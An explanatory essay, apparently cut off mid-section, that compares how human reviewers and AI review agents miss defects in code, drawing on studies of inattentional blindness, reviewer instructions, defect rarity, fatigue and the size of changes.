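# What Human and AI Code Reviewers Miss, and Whether to Combine Them

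## Code review and the three ways a defect can be missed

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to software before the project accepts it. It began as a formal procedure. In 1976 Michael Fagan set out a process called "inspection", in which reviewers met to go through the code together. Most organisations now use a lighter version, in which reviewers read the change on screen when it suits them and write comments next to the lines. Language models have recently come into use as reviewers too. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects that use AI reviewers, and an AI reviewer had started 56% of the conversations.

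People and models both miss defects (faults in the code). Using both helps mainly if they tend to miss different defects, and comparing what they miss requires terms that apply to both.

### One change, two reviewers

A change normally arrives as a pull request, which contains a title, the author's description and a diff showing the lines added, removed or altered. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) wrote one such change for an experiment with 150 developers. Its 160 lines of Java let people register with a web service and contain two security flaws that the researchers planted, known as seeded defects. When the database reports an error, one line copies the failed query, including the user's email address and unencrypted password, into an error log. Another line selects MD5, a method of scrambling passwords that attackers can break quickly.

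A person who reviews this pull request gets the title, the description and the diff, and can open the rest of the project if needed. Reviewers tend to begin with a quick pass. *Analyzing and Interpreting Eye Movements in C++* (Hauser, Grabinger and colleagues, 2024) cites an eye-tracking result that reviewers have typically viewed about 73% of the code by the time 30% of the review has passed. After that they slow down and return to particular places, perhaps following a variable from one method to another. They write comments, each attached to a line or a small block, and either approve the change or ask for more work. When people reviewed human-written code in Zhong's sample, 31% of their opening comments were attempts to understand it, such as "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?", and about half of the conversations went beyond one round.

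A review agent is a language model with tools for reading and searching a code repository. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a change's title, description and diff, a copy of the whole repository and written instructions on how to review. They did not tell it that the change contained a bug. In each turn, the model requests an action, such as opening a file or searching for a name, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Given the registration change, an agent might open the logging code to find out where error messages go. It could also run the program, but agents seldom do. The best performer, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, executed code in under 10% of its turns. Half of its runs ended by turn 35. It took about ten minutes and $3 per change to produce a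 list of about six findings, which it ranked by severity.

Zhong and colleagues found that, on live projects, at least 85% of the conversations an agent opened ended with the agent's first comment. Most of those comments stated a weakness and proposed a fix, without asking a question.

### Functional and maintainability defects

A functional defect, such as the line that leaks passwords, makes the program behave wrongly when it runs. A maintainability defect doesn't affect how the program behaves, but it makes the code harder to understand or change. Examples include a misleading name, a duplicated block, and a method in the wrong class.

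Reviewers report far more maintainability defects than functional ones. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) studied nine reviews at a company that makes engineering-design software, which found 388 defects, and 23 reviews by students, which found 371. About three quarters of the findings had no effect on the software's visible functionality. After the researchers removed false positives, the maintainability share was 77% at the company and 85% among the students. They counted doubtful cases as functional, so any bias from this would understate the maintainability share. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* manually classified over 1,400 changes that resulted from review in two projects and also found that 75% concerned maintainability and 25% functionality.

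These figures count the defects reviewers raised, which may differ a good deal from the defects the code contained. Programmers in both of Mäntylä and Lassenius's settings had tested their code before review, and testing removes functional defects but not bad names. The low functional share could therefore mean that few functional defects were left, or that plenty were left and reviewers missed them. To find out which, researchers need to give reviewers code whose defects are already known.

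These proportions don't match what developers want from review. Bird and Bacchelli's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* found that teams at Microsoft reviewed code mainly to catch defects, but that the reviews dealt with defects less than people expected. The programmer Glyph argues in *What Is Code Review For?* that review is not for catching bugs at all, because people are bad at it and automated tests are better. That understates what review achieves. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an estimate that reviews catch 60% of product defects, and a quarter of a long list of findings can still include an important defect.

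Agents make a different mix of comments, and the mix varies by product. About 40% of the agent comments in Zhong's sample pointed out functional defects, and most of the rest proposed improvements. The share pointing out defects was 99% for the coding tool Cursor and 20% for Claude Code. Such a wide gap probably depends as much on how each vendor configures its reviewer as on what the underlying model can detect.

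### Recall and false alarms

Suppose a code change contains ten defects, all planted by experimenters. A reviewer reports eight defects, but only six are real and the other two are correct code. Recall is the share of known defects that the reviewer reports, in this case 60%. The four unreported defects are misses. The two mistaken reports are false alarms, which make up a quarter of the reports. A more cautious reviewer who reports three defects, all real, has a recall of 30% and no false alarms. Recall means little without a measure of false alarms, because a reviewer who flags every line has a recall of 100% but is useless.

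For agents, the length of the list of findings matters too, because a busy developer may read only the top. Yang and colleagues therefore use recall@k, the proportion of tasks in which the known bug appears among the agent's first *k* findings. The Claude Opus 5 agent scored 48.3% for *k* = 1, 79.6% for *k* = 5 and 86.0% for *k* = 10 on bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged.

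Yang and colleagues took their bugs from project histories instead of planting them. A person had noticed and confirmed each bug, so the count excludes bugs that nobody noticed. When an agent's report matches no known bug, it may be a false alarm or a real defect that the project never recorded, so this kind of benchmark measures recall much better than it measures false alarms.

### Not looking, not noticing, misjudging

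Recall measures how many defects a reviewer misses, but not how the misses happen. Radiologists have the same difficulty with missed tumours that turn out, in hindsight, to have been visible on the X-ray. In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, and used them to sort the misses into three types. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) summarises the scheme. In a search error, the clinician's eyes never land on the nodule. In a recognition error, they land on it briefly and move on, with no sign that the clinician noticed anything. In a decision error, they stay on it for a long time or keep returning, but the clinician does not report it, apparently having judged it harmless. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision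 errors, so the clinician had looked at the nodule in roughly seven misses out of ten.

The sorting depends on two cut-offs, reported in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. A gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule counted as looking at it, and 600 milliseconds separated recognition errors from decision errors. Both are open to objection. People can take in some things well away from where they are looking, at a distance that depends on the task. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* adds that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so a single time limit may put some misses in the wrong class.

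Asking readers where they looked would be worse instead. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then marked where they thought they had looked. They were no more accurate than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. So when a developer says "I never saw that line", that is weak evidence that they didn't look at it.

Researchers have also tracked the eyes of people reading code. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, had 32 practitioners review short Python files. The researchers marked off regions of the code in advance and added up the fixations (pauses of the eye longer than 200 milliseconds) in each. Hauser and colleagues applied radiology's models of image reading to 34 programmers, whose eye movements fitted a pattern of a quick scan followed by closer inspection.

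The 600-millisecond limit does not work for code, though, because reading takes time and a fault often lies in how one line relates to another, rather than in a single spot like a nodule. In *Improving Industrial Cybersecurity Training*, Correia, Pinto-Albuquerque and colleagues (2024) tracked 12 security professionals as they read five flawed pieces of C++. Average time on the faulty lines ranged from 23 to 100 seconds. By the radiologists' rule, nearly every miss would count as a decision error, even when the reader had no idea that anything was wrong. Looking at a faulty line for a long time does not guarantee seeing the fault. Ten of the twelve missed a fault that let the program write outside its allotted memory, although the group spent an average of 51 seconds on the lines responsible. Correia and colleagues also report that people who missed a flaw looked at it for longer, on average,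 than people who found it, but their heat maps suggest the opposite for most of the examples, and 12 participants are too few to settle the question.

Telling recognition errors from decision errors in code therefore requires evidence besides gaze, such as what the reviewer wrote or said afterwards. One of Braz's participants missed the MD5 line and explained that they had expected another part of the software could configure the method. If that recollection is right, the miss was a decision error, which an eye tracker alone could not have identified.

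An agent's log of its tool calls can partly substitute for a gaze record. For each failed review, Yang and colleagues checked whether the agent had opened the file containing the bug, whether its review discussed that file, and whether the discussion gave the correct diagnosis. Never opening the file corresponds to a search error, opening it without mentioning it resembles a recognition error, and discussing it but getting the diagnosis wrong is closest to a decision error. Most of the misses occurred after the agent had opened the right file. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that repair bugs, comparing the files and functions each agent visited with those changed in a known correct repair.

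The likeness is limited because a model has no gaze. A person sees only a few words clearly at a time, but when an agent opens a file, all the text that the tool returns enters the model's input at once. An agent that has read the whole diff of the registration change has taken in the password line, so a search error on that line is close to impossible, whereas a tired person can scroll past it. The log also has no equivalent of dwell time. It records that a file was opened, but not which of its lines affected the answer. "Opened and not mentioned" therefore covers both faults that the model passed over and faults that it considered but left out as minor. The second kind of omission can easily happen when the instructions ask for important findings only, as in Yang's main tests. A review may also discuss the right file for reasons unrelated to the bug.

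### Inattentional blindness and its neighbours

The radiologists' scheme identifies the point at which a miss happened, and inattentional blindness is one possible cause. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines it as failing to notice something fully visible but unexpected while attention is on another task, as when people counting basketball passes overlook a person in a gorilla suit. Viewers may well be looking at the object when they miss it, which would make the miss a recognition error.

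Braz and colleagues asked developers to review code containing a line that writes passwords to the log. Of the 33 asked for an ordinary review, one found the problem, and that person worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. Of 41 others told to look at security, 19 found it. Their instructions defined a vulnerability but taught them nothing about logs. This implies that many in the first group would have recognised the problem if they had been thinking about security. The most common reason they gave for missing it was that they had been concentrating on something else, such as structure or readability. This is the pattern one would expect from inattentional blindness.

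A reviewer who doesn't know that a password in a log is dangerous can read the line with full attention and still miss the defect, and a hint that the code has a security problem does not help. Twenty-two of the 41 missed the line despite the instruction, and some of them said they lacked the knowledge. An earlier experiment, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), used such a hint to separate the two causes. Of 146 developers, 45% found the flaw unprompted, another 14% found it after a warning that one existed, and 41% never did. The 14% must have known enough to recognise it, but the warning also got them to read the code again, and some may have needed only a second reading.

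A careless reviewer skims the method or approves it unread. The gaze record would show little or no time on the line, and the reviewer would also miss the kinds of faults they were supposed to be looking for. Inattentional blindness affects diligent people too. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 74 samples that found little link between cognitive ability and noticing unexpected objects. But personal traits do matter when people search for things they expect. Among airport baggage screeners, for example, conscientiousness predicted who missed targets. If the same holds for code, picking more careful reviewers would reduce careless misses but would help much less with the password line.

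Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that recurs without consequence. A reviewer who has approved a thousand harmless logging calls may have stopped reading them. If habituation is the cause, misses should become more frequent as the reviewer sees more harmless examples. Inattentional blindness requires no earlier exposure, so it can cause a reviewer to miss a defect in the first logging call they ever see.

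Even the password line does not strictly meet the definition. Hults and colleagues require that the missed object be entirely unexpected and that the main task not involve detecting it. A code reviewer is looking for problems, and a leaked password is a problem, so the reviewer may have been giving it slight attention all along. Using the term for code review extends its laboratory meaning to cover a reviewer who is looking for one kind of fault and fails to see another kind in plain view.

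## Why human reviewers miss defects in plain view

Someone doing a demanding task notices what the task calls for and filters out much of the rest. Psychologists call this readiness to notice some things and not others an attentional set. A code reviewer's attentional set comes from the instructions, habit, and guesses about what is likely to be wrong with the change.

### How an attentional set hides a visible object

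In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) asked people to watch a video and count the basketball passes made by players in white shirts, ignoring the players in black. Partway through, a woman in a gorilla suit walked in, faced the camera, thumped her chest and left. Half the viewers missed her. Simons adds in *But Did You See the Gorilla?* that some of them had looked right at her.

Viewers who count passes by the players in black notice the gorilla more often because its colour matches the players they are following, according to Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Failures of Awareness*. The gorilla's distance from those players made no apparent difference. In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris took this to mean that people attend to objects and events, not positions. If the same holds for code, a reviewer can easily miss a defect on the line next to the one they are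 studying.

Later experiments replaced the players with black and white shapes that bounce around a computer screen. Hults and colleagues recount that people who tracked the black shapes noticed an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one, while people who tracked the white shapes noticed the light grey one more often. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports an experiment in which 29% of people missed an extra object in the colour they were tracking, and 87% missed one in the colour they were ignoring.

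People can miss unexpected events even when they expect a surprise. In 2010 Simons made a second video for viewers who already knew about the gorilla. They watched for it and saw it, but missed other unexpected events.

In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe tested whether experts would miss a gorilla while doing their own job. They asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules in five CT scans, each a stack of 100 to 500 images with about ten nodules. In the last scan they hid a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the 24 did not report it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that the radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images containing the gorilla, and that 12 of those who missed it had looked directly at it, so they failed to recognize it rather than to find it. The gorilla was dark and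 lung nodules show up bright, so an attentional set for bright spots would have filtered it out.

Hults and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests radiologists also miss abnormalities that matter, not just a cartoon gorilla they can safely ignore. Fifty radiologists marked lung nodules in a series of chest scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three failed to report the mass, which lay outside the chest wall, where nobody looks for lung nodules. Fifteen failed to report the lymph nodes.

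### Expertise gives little protection

Experience seems to help people notice unexpected things only slightly, even though a task that has become easy should leave them some attention to spare. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 samples from ten articles, with 1,153 people. The tasks included reading scans, watching surgery and judging traffic scenes. The unexpected thing was missed by 62% of novices and 56% of experts.

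After weighting the samples, Ekelund and colleagues estimated that the experts' odds of noticing (the number who noticed divided by the number who did not) were 1.33 times the novices' odds. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 2.28, so the data are consistent with a moderate advantage for experts, no advantage, or a small disadvantage. One correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, cut the ratio to 1.06. The median sample had 73 people, and a single study would need over 1,000 to detect an effect of this size reliably.

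The results behind the average also vary widely. In a simulated traffic stop, 50 of 75 experienced police officers noticed a pistol on the dashboard, compared with 42 of 100 trainees. But medical students were better than qualified anaesthesiologists at spotting signs of trouble in a filmed operation. Ekelund and colleagues suggest that expertise frees attention only once a task has become automatic. The radiologists who missed the gorilla found 55% of the nodules, so the search was still hard work for them. Code review probably doesn't become automatic either, at least when the code is unfamiliar.

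Training can even make people more likely to miss something in plain view. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of prints matched. For half of each group, the last pair included a print with a gorilla's outline across most of it, formed from thickened ridges. Two of 20 analysts noticed it, compared with nine of 20 novices. The analysts were much better at matching prints and took about twice as long over the final pair, so carelessness does not explain the result. Robson and Tangen attribute it to analysts learning to disregard ridge thickness, which varies with the pressure of the finger. A developer who has learned to skip routine logging code could similarly miss a faulty log line that a novice would notice.

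This experiment was small, and its result depends on who counts as having noticed the gorilla. Robson and Tangen included people who mentioned it only in answer to a follow-up question. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they counted only people who mentioned it while comparing the prints. A smaller gorilla at the edge of the print produced no significant difference under either count.

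### What people register without reporting it

These experiments rely on people's own reports of what they noticed. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* tested such reports in five experiments with 25,000 people. In the first, participants judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. On the fourth flash, a red line appeared off to one side, and 28.6% said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told participants there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had noticed nothing, 63.6% chose correctly, where guessing alone would give 50%. If some of them knew the side and the rest guessed, about 27% must have known. The researchers favour another possibility, that awareness comes in degrees and many people had a faint impression of the line.

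To find out why people would deny seeing something they had partly seen, the researchers added trials with no extra object. In the last experiment, 71% of people said yes when there was an object, and about 7% said yes when there was none. Signal detection theory uses these two rates, the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*, to separate how well people can tell the two cases apart from how willing they are to say yes:

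- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. For these rates, *z*(*H*) is about 0.55 and *z*(*F*) is about −1.45, so *d′* is 2.0 and *c* is 0.45. A *c* of zero would mean that people favoured neither answer. The positive value here means that they leaned towards "no", wanting fairly strong evidence before saying they had seen something.

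In that last experiment, people who denied seeing the object showed little sensitivity to its colour (*d′* = 0.12) or shape (*d′* = 0.23), even though it stayed on screen for several seconds. Inattention therefore seems to degrade perception severely but not always abolish it. For code reviewers, the result is often the same as if they had seen nothing, because a vague impression that something is wrong doesn't help unless they follow it up or write a comment.

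### Misses of attention and misses of knowledge

Recognising a flaw in code takes knowledge, so reviewers can miss one either because they don't notice the code or because they don't know it is flawed. In the warning experiment from *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, the balance between these two kinds of miss depended heavily on the flaw.

The 146 participants reviewed about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The researchers had planted one of two flaws in the code, both of which involved accepting outside input without checking it. Eighty people got code that pastes an employee's ID straight into a database query. An attacker who types query language instead of an ID can change what the query does, a textbook attack called SQL injection. The other 66 got code that lets an employee buy any number of extra holiday days, including a negative number,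 which makes the company pay the employee. The researchers did not mention security until the first review was over. They then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and asked anyone who had not found it to look again.

| Planted flaw | Reviewers | Found in first review | Found after warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
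| Unchecked quantity | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |

After the warning, 46% of those who had initially missed the injection found it, but only 13% of those who had initially missed the unchecked quantity did. These figures are best read as minimums for the share of misses caused by inattention, because people can still overlook a flaw after a warning.

That seems to have happened often with the unchecked quantity. When asked why they had missed it, people mentioned lack of attention ten times, a focus on other aspects of the code nine times, and lack of knowledge or experience only six times. Another eight mentions came from people who had mistaken a different bug for the vulnerability. For the injection, lack of knowledge was the most common reason, with seven mentions. People are poor judges of their own attention, so these explanations are limited evidence, but they are reason enough not to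 attribute all 60 of the final misses to lack of knowledge.

The experiment had no group that reread the code without a warning, but there is a hint that a second reading alone does little. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug involving an unusual input. In the first review, 76 of the 146 found it, and nobody found it in the second. This isn't conclusive, since people hunting for a vulnerability had little reason to report an ordinary bug.

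In a few cases the warning affected only what people reported. Three mentions came from participants who had noticed the injection the first time but weren't confident it was a problem. Their hesitation resembles the tendency to answer "no" in the laboratory.

Knowledge and attention are also harder to separate than the study's design suggests, because knowledge can direct attention. One person who found the injection explained that "whenever I see an SQL statement, I consider the possibility of injection". The flaw involving a negative number of holidays has no such familiar cue, although it has the same cause and much the same remedy. How often participants reviewed code, and whether they thought about vulnerabilities while writing it, predicted who found the flaw in the first review. Years of professional experience did not, which fits the weak effect of expertise in the laboratory.

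### What a security instruction changes

The later experiment by Braz and colleagues used the registration change that leaks passwords to a log and uses MD5. Each of the 150 participants received one of four sets of instructions at random and reviewed the code only once, which avoids the problem of the second reading.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found leaked password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
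| Ordinary review | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues report that a security instruction made people eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is a ratio of odds, and the effect looks smaller in percentages. Eight of the 33 people with ordinary instructions (24%) found at least one flaw, compared with 84 of the 117 others (72%). The odds were therefore about eight times higher, at 2.5 compared with 0.32, while the share of successful reviewers tripled. That is still a very large gain from a short instruction that did not reveal whether the code contained a flaw.

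The checklists added no significant benefit. This is surprising, because both lists covered the two planted flaws and the short one included only items that applied to the change. Lack of knowledge is again part of the explanation. A question about weak algorithms does not help someone who believes that MD5 is strong, and one participant with a checklist had judged it "a good choice". Others read the list only after finishing the review, or ignored it. Some participants did go back and find the leaked password because of a checklist item, and 32 of the 76 who had a list called it helpful.

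The experiment had about 40 people in each group, too few to detect a modest benefit such as the seven-point difference for MD5 between the short checklist and the instruction alone. Every group that got a checklist was also asked to look for security problems, so a checklist might still help reviewers who are given no particular focus.

The instruction may also have changed what reviewers thought their job was. Three people with ordinary instructions said finding the MD5 problem was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be "some separate security assessment". Someone who thinks this way might see the line, have doubts about it and let it pass.

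### When an earlier comment directs the next reviewer

Reviewers on most projects can see each other's comments, which could steer their attention much as an instruction does. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested this with 85 developers. The researchers expected a comment about one bug to help reviewers find similar bugs and to distract them from different ones.

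Each developer reviewed one of two code changes, and each change contained three planted bugs, two of them of the same type. Half the developers saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of those two bugs. The researchers then counted how many developers found the other bug of that type and how many found the bug of a different type.

In the first change, the matching bugs were missing checks for null, the value Java uses for "no object here". A program crashes if it tries to use null as an object. Reviewers seldom look for missing null checks on a method's inputs, because they expect the calling code to have checked them. Two of the 17 developers who did not see the comment found the second missing check, compared with 13 of the 21 who saw it. All the developers were told to find as many bugs as possible and to ignore style and design, so those who did not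 see the comment were already looking for functional defects, but most still missed a type that they did not habitually check for.

In the second change, the comment pointed out a mistake in handling an unusual input, which reviewers do normally look for. Ten of the 22 people who saw the comment found the twin, compared with eight of the 25 who didn't see it, which is not a significant difference. Yet half of those who saw the comment said it had influenced them extremely, another sign that people judge their own attention poorly.

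Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments serve as useful reminders and do not distract. Their evidence that comments work as reminders is good, at least for one neglected type of bug, but their evidence that comments do not distract is weaker. In the first change, 14 of 17 developers (82%) found the bug of the other type without the comment, and 14 of 21 (67%) found it with the comment. Chance could easily produce such a difference in groups this small, but real distraction could too. In the second change, the rate fell from 64% to 59%. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger sample would have revealed at most a trivial effect, but a loss of 15 percentage points would matter if it were real.

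### How much of this is inattentional blindness

None of the three code experiments shows inattentional blindness in the strict sense, because people reviewing code are already looking for faults. The participants who had no security instruction come closest to it. Those who had a warning or a security instruction knew what sort of thing to look for, so psychologists would call their task divided attention.

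Hults and colleagues also require a direct measure of noticing, which these experiments only partly provide. The researchers read the participants' comments and asked them afterwards whether they had found the flaw, but did not track their eye movements. A security instruction could have made people read the logging code more closely, helped them recognise a danger in a line they would have read anyway, or made them readier to report a doubt. Only the second resembles the case of the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it.

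The experiments show that instructions and cues affect what reviewers find, and for some flaws the effect is very large. But the evidence covers only a handful of flaws in short pieces of unfamiliar Java, which volunteers reviewed online with nothing at stake. Reviewers who know a codebase and must live with the consequences may be more attentive, although some participants said they never consider vulnerabilities in review.

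Choosing more careful people does little to stop them missing truly unexpected things, so for those misses Hults and colleagues suggest adding a review by someone with different expectations or a different goal, for whom the overlooked object would be relevant. In code review, a second reader with the same instructions and habits as the first may therefore add much less than one who is looking for something else. The second reader could be a language model, though what a model reports also depends on its instructions.

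## How repetition, rarity and volume lower human detection

People miss things even when they know exactly what to look for. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe asked 20 students to look for a letter T among Ls. People usually miss 5% to 10% of the targets in such tasks, even though every letter is clearly visible. Each screen appeared twice, so the researchers could check whether a student who missed a T once was likely to miss it again. A student who misses 10% of the Ts at random each time should miss only 1% both times (10% of 10%), but one who cannot find certain Ts could miss up to 10% both times. The results almost exactly matched the random pattern. With faint letters on a noisy background, some of the misses did recur.

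Code reviewers presumably have random lapses too, and four other mechanisms can add to them. These mechanisms have different causes, but all four may occur in one long, repetitive review.

| Mechanism | Misses increase with | Where the main evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | the number of times something harmless has recurred | security warnings |
| Prevalence effect | the rarity of defects | visual search, road hazards, medical images |
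| Vigilance decrement | time spent on the task | monitoring tasks, with weak evidence from code review |
| Load | the amount of code and the number of parts to relate | code review |

### Repeated warnings

The best evidence on habituation concerns the security warnings that computers and phones show before a risky action. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them the same warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling. It fell much less when the warning's appearance changed each time.

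A weaker brain response to a warning may mean that a familiar image takes less effort to process, rather than that people ignore it. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) also studied behaviour in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They first tracked brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week, and found that attention to the warnings declined but partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment that followed, people installing apps on their phones heeded permission warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller for those whose warnings varied in appearance.

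These experiments did not involve code. Most code varies far more than a warning box, so reviewers are most likely to habituate to the parts of a review that barely change, such as generated files, routine logging calls and automated comments. They might stop reading these after seeing them a few times, and a night's rest would only partly restore their attention.

The prompts that coding agents show before they run a command or edit a file more closely resemble security warnings. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these prompts. That figure alone doesn't show habituation, because most of the requests may deserve approval. It would be evidence of habituation if users approved a larger share of harmful requests as they saw more prompts.

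### Rare defects

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Li and colleagues attribute such misses to two changes in behaviour. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. In code review, someone who stops early would approve a change before reading all of it. A reviewer who wants stronger evidence would read a suspicious line and decide that it is probably fine.

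Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, come close to isolating the stricter criterion. They showed drivers dashboard videos lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. The clips were too short for anyone to save time by stopping early. Each experiment compared the same people at two levels of prevalence.

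| Experiment | Share of clips with a hazard | Missed when rarer | Missed when more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every answer | 4% or 50% | 39.7% | 18.2% |
| No feedback on individual answers | 4% or 50% | 26.6% | 23.6% |
| Feedback on misses only | 4% or 50% | 25.6% | 16.1% |
| Feedback, with a chance to correct the answer | 4% or 50% | 34.1% | 18.0% |
| Feedback, with rarer hazards | 1% or 10% | 56.9% | 36.6% |

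In the first experiment, misses more than doubled when hazards became rare, while false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Sensitivity (*d′*) did not change significantly, but the bias towards answering "no" (*c*) rose from 0.24 to 0.99. The drivers could apparently see the hazards about as well as before but reported fewer of them. The effect remained when people could correct their answers, so pressing the usual button out of habit could not fully explain it.

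In the last experiment, Kosovicheva and colleagues also warned half of the 32 participants that people often miss rare events and asked them to look out for the hazards. The warning made no significant difference, but each person saw only five hazards at the 1% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Feedback matters a good deal, since without it the difference between 26.6% and 23.6% was small enough to be chance. Code reviewers get uneven feedback, because an author will often answer a mistaken comment within hours, while a missed defect may take months to surface and may never be traced to the review. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers similarly notice when they braked for nothing, and that this may make them less likely to respond to real hazards. The same could happen to a reviewer who has raised several false alarms.

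Knowing that targets are rare can also make people stricter about reporting them, even without feedback. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. The researchers told them what share was cancerous but gave no feedback during the main task. When the share was 10%, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Majority votes among seven students raised the miss rate further, because voting amplifies whichever answer most people favour. Code review does not require a majority, since one person's comment is enough to raise a problem. But if all the reviewers expect a clean change, they may all hesitate to flag the same doubtful line.

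Code review differs from searching for hazards or cells because reviewers usually find something minor to comment on, even when a change has no functional defect. These minor findings might keep them reading for longer or use up their attention. The prevalence effect is therefore a plausible explanation for missed defects in code review, but its size there is unknown.

### Time spent reviewing

Many guides tell reviewers to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. The general idea goes back to research on people who monitor displays. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people watching a clock-like dial for the pointer's occasional double steps detected fewer of them after the first half hour.

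It is hard to say how quickly performance declines in code review, because the targets vary and the task is mentally demanding. Kosovicheva and colleagues cite findings that varied targets lessen the decline and mental demand increases it. They also cite work that attributes the decline to a stricter criterion for reporting a target instead of a loss of sensitivity, which would make it resemble the prevalence effect.

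SmartBear, a company that sells review software, popularised the 60-to-90-minute limit on code review sessions. Its advice draws on a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, covering 3.2 million lines of code. The study found fewer defects per line when reviewers read large changes or read quickly. But nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so a low count could mean either cleaner code or worse reviewing. Large changes also take longer to review, so the effects of time and size are hard to separate. In its guide, SmartBear justifies the time limit itself with other studies and a general rule that concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes.

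More informative evidence comes from an experiment designed to test something else. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, reports how 50 people, mostly professional developers, reviewed one small change and then two large ones from a text editor's codebase. The median session took 84 minutes, and the order of the two large changes was random. On average, participants found 3.7 defects in 30.0 minutes on the first large change and 3.0 defects in 20.7 minutes on the second.

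The participants found 19% fewer defects in 31% less time. Their defects per minute rose slightly, whereas a loss of concentration would probably have lowered them. They seem to have stopped sooner rather than read less effectively. This is not conclusive, because reviewers tend to find the easy defects first, which gives shorter reviews a higher rate. How tired people said they were at the start was only weakly related to how many defects they found. However, thirteen others dropped out during the second large review, and they may have been the most tired.

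Khojah and colleagues had participants review four files in an hour-long session and found no credible effect of a file's place in the session on how long people looked at the marked regions. They did not measure how many faults people found, so detection may still have declined. Overall, the evidence suggests that people put less into later reviews, but it gives no reason to think that performance falls sharply at 60 or 90 minutes, so the limit is most useful as a reminder to take breaks.

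### Large changes and how they are arranged

Researchers have studied load in code review more directly than the other mechanisms. To understand a change, reviewers must keep several pieces of it in working memory, the limited store people use while processing information. For example, in the small change from the experiment by Baum and colleagues, one part defined a method that takes a column's old position followed by its new one, and another part called the method with the two positions swapped. Each part looks fine alone, so a reviewer has to compare them to see the fault. This is called a delocalised defect.

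The small change had 31 visible lines and three defects, and participants found 59% of the defects. The large changes had 490 and 233 lines, with nine and ten defects respectively, and participants found 35%. The defects differed in difficulty, so the fairest comparison uses only swapped arguments, which appeared in both the small change and the 490-line one. In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants (76%) found the swap. Of the 25 who had the 490-line change as their first large review, nine (36%) found one of its two swaps and eight (32%) found the other. Ten people found the swap in the small change but then missed the one that nine had found, and nobody missed the swap in the small change and then found that one.

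Everyone reviewed the small change first, when they were fresher. Fatigue probably explains little of this gap, however, because people found the swaps about as often when the 490-line change came last. Length doesn't fully explain the gap either. Participants found the same share of defects in the 233-line change as in the 490-line one, which was longer but had simpler logic.

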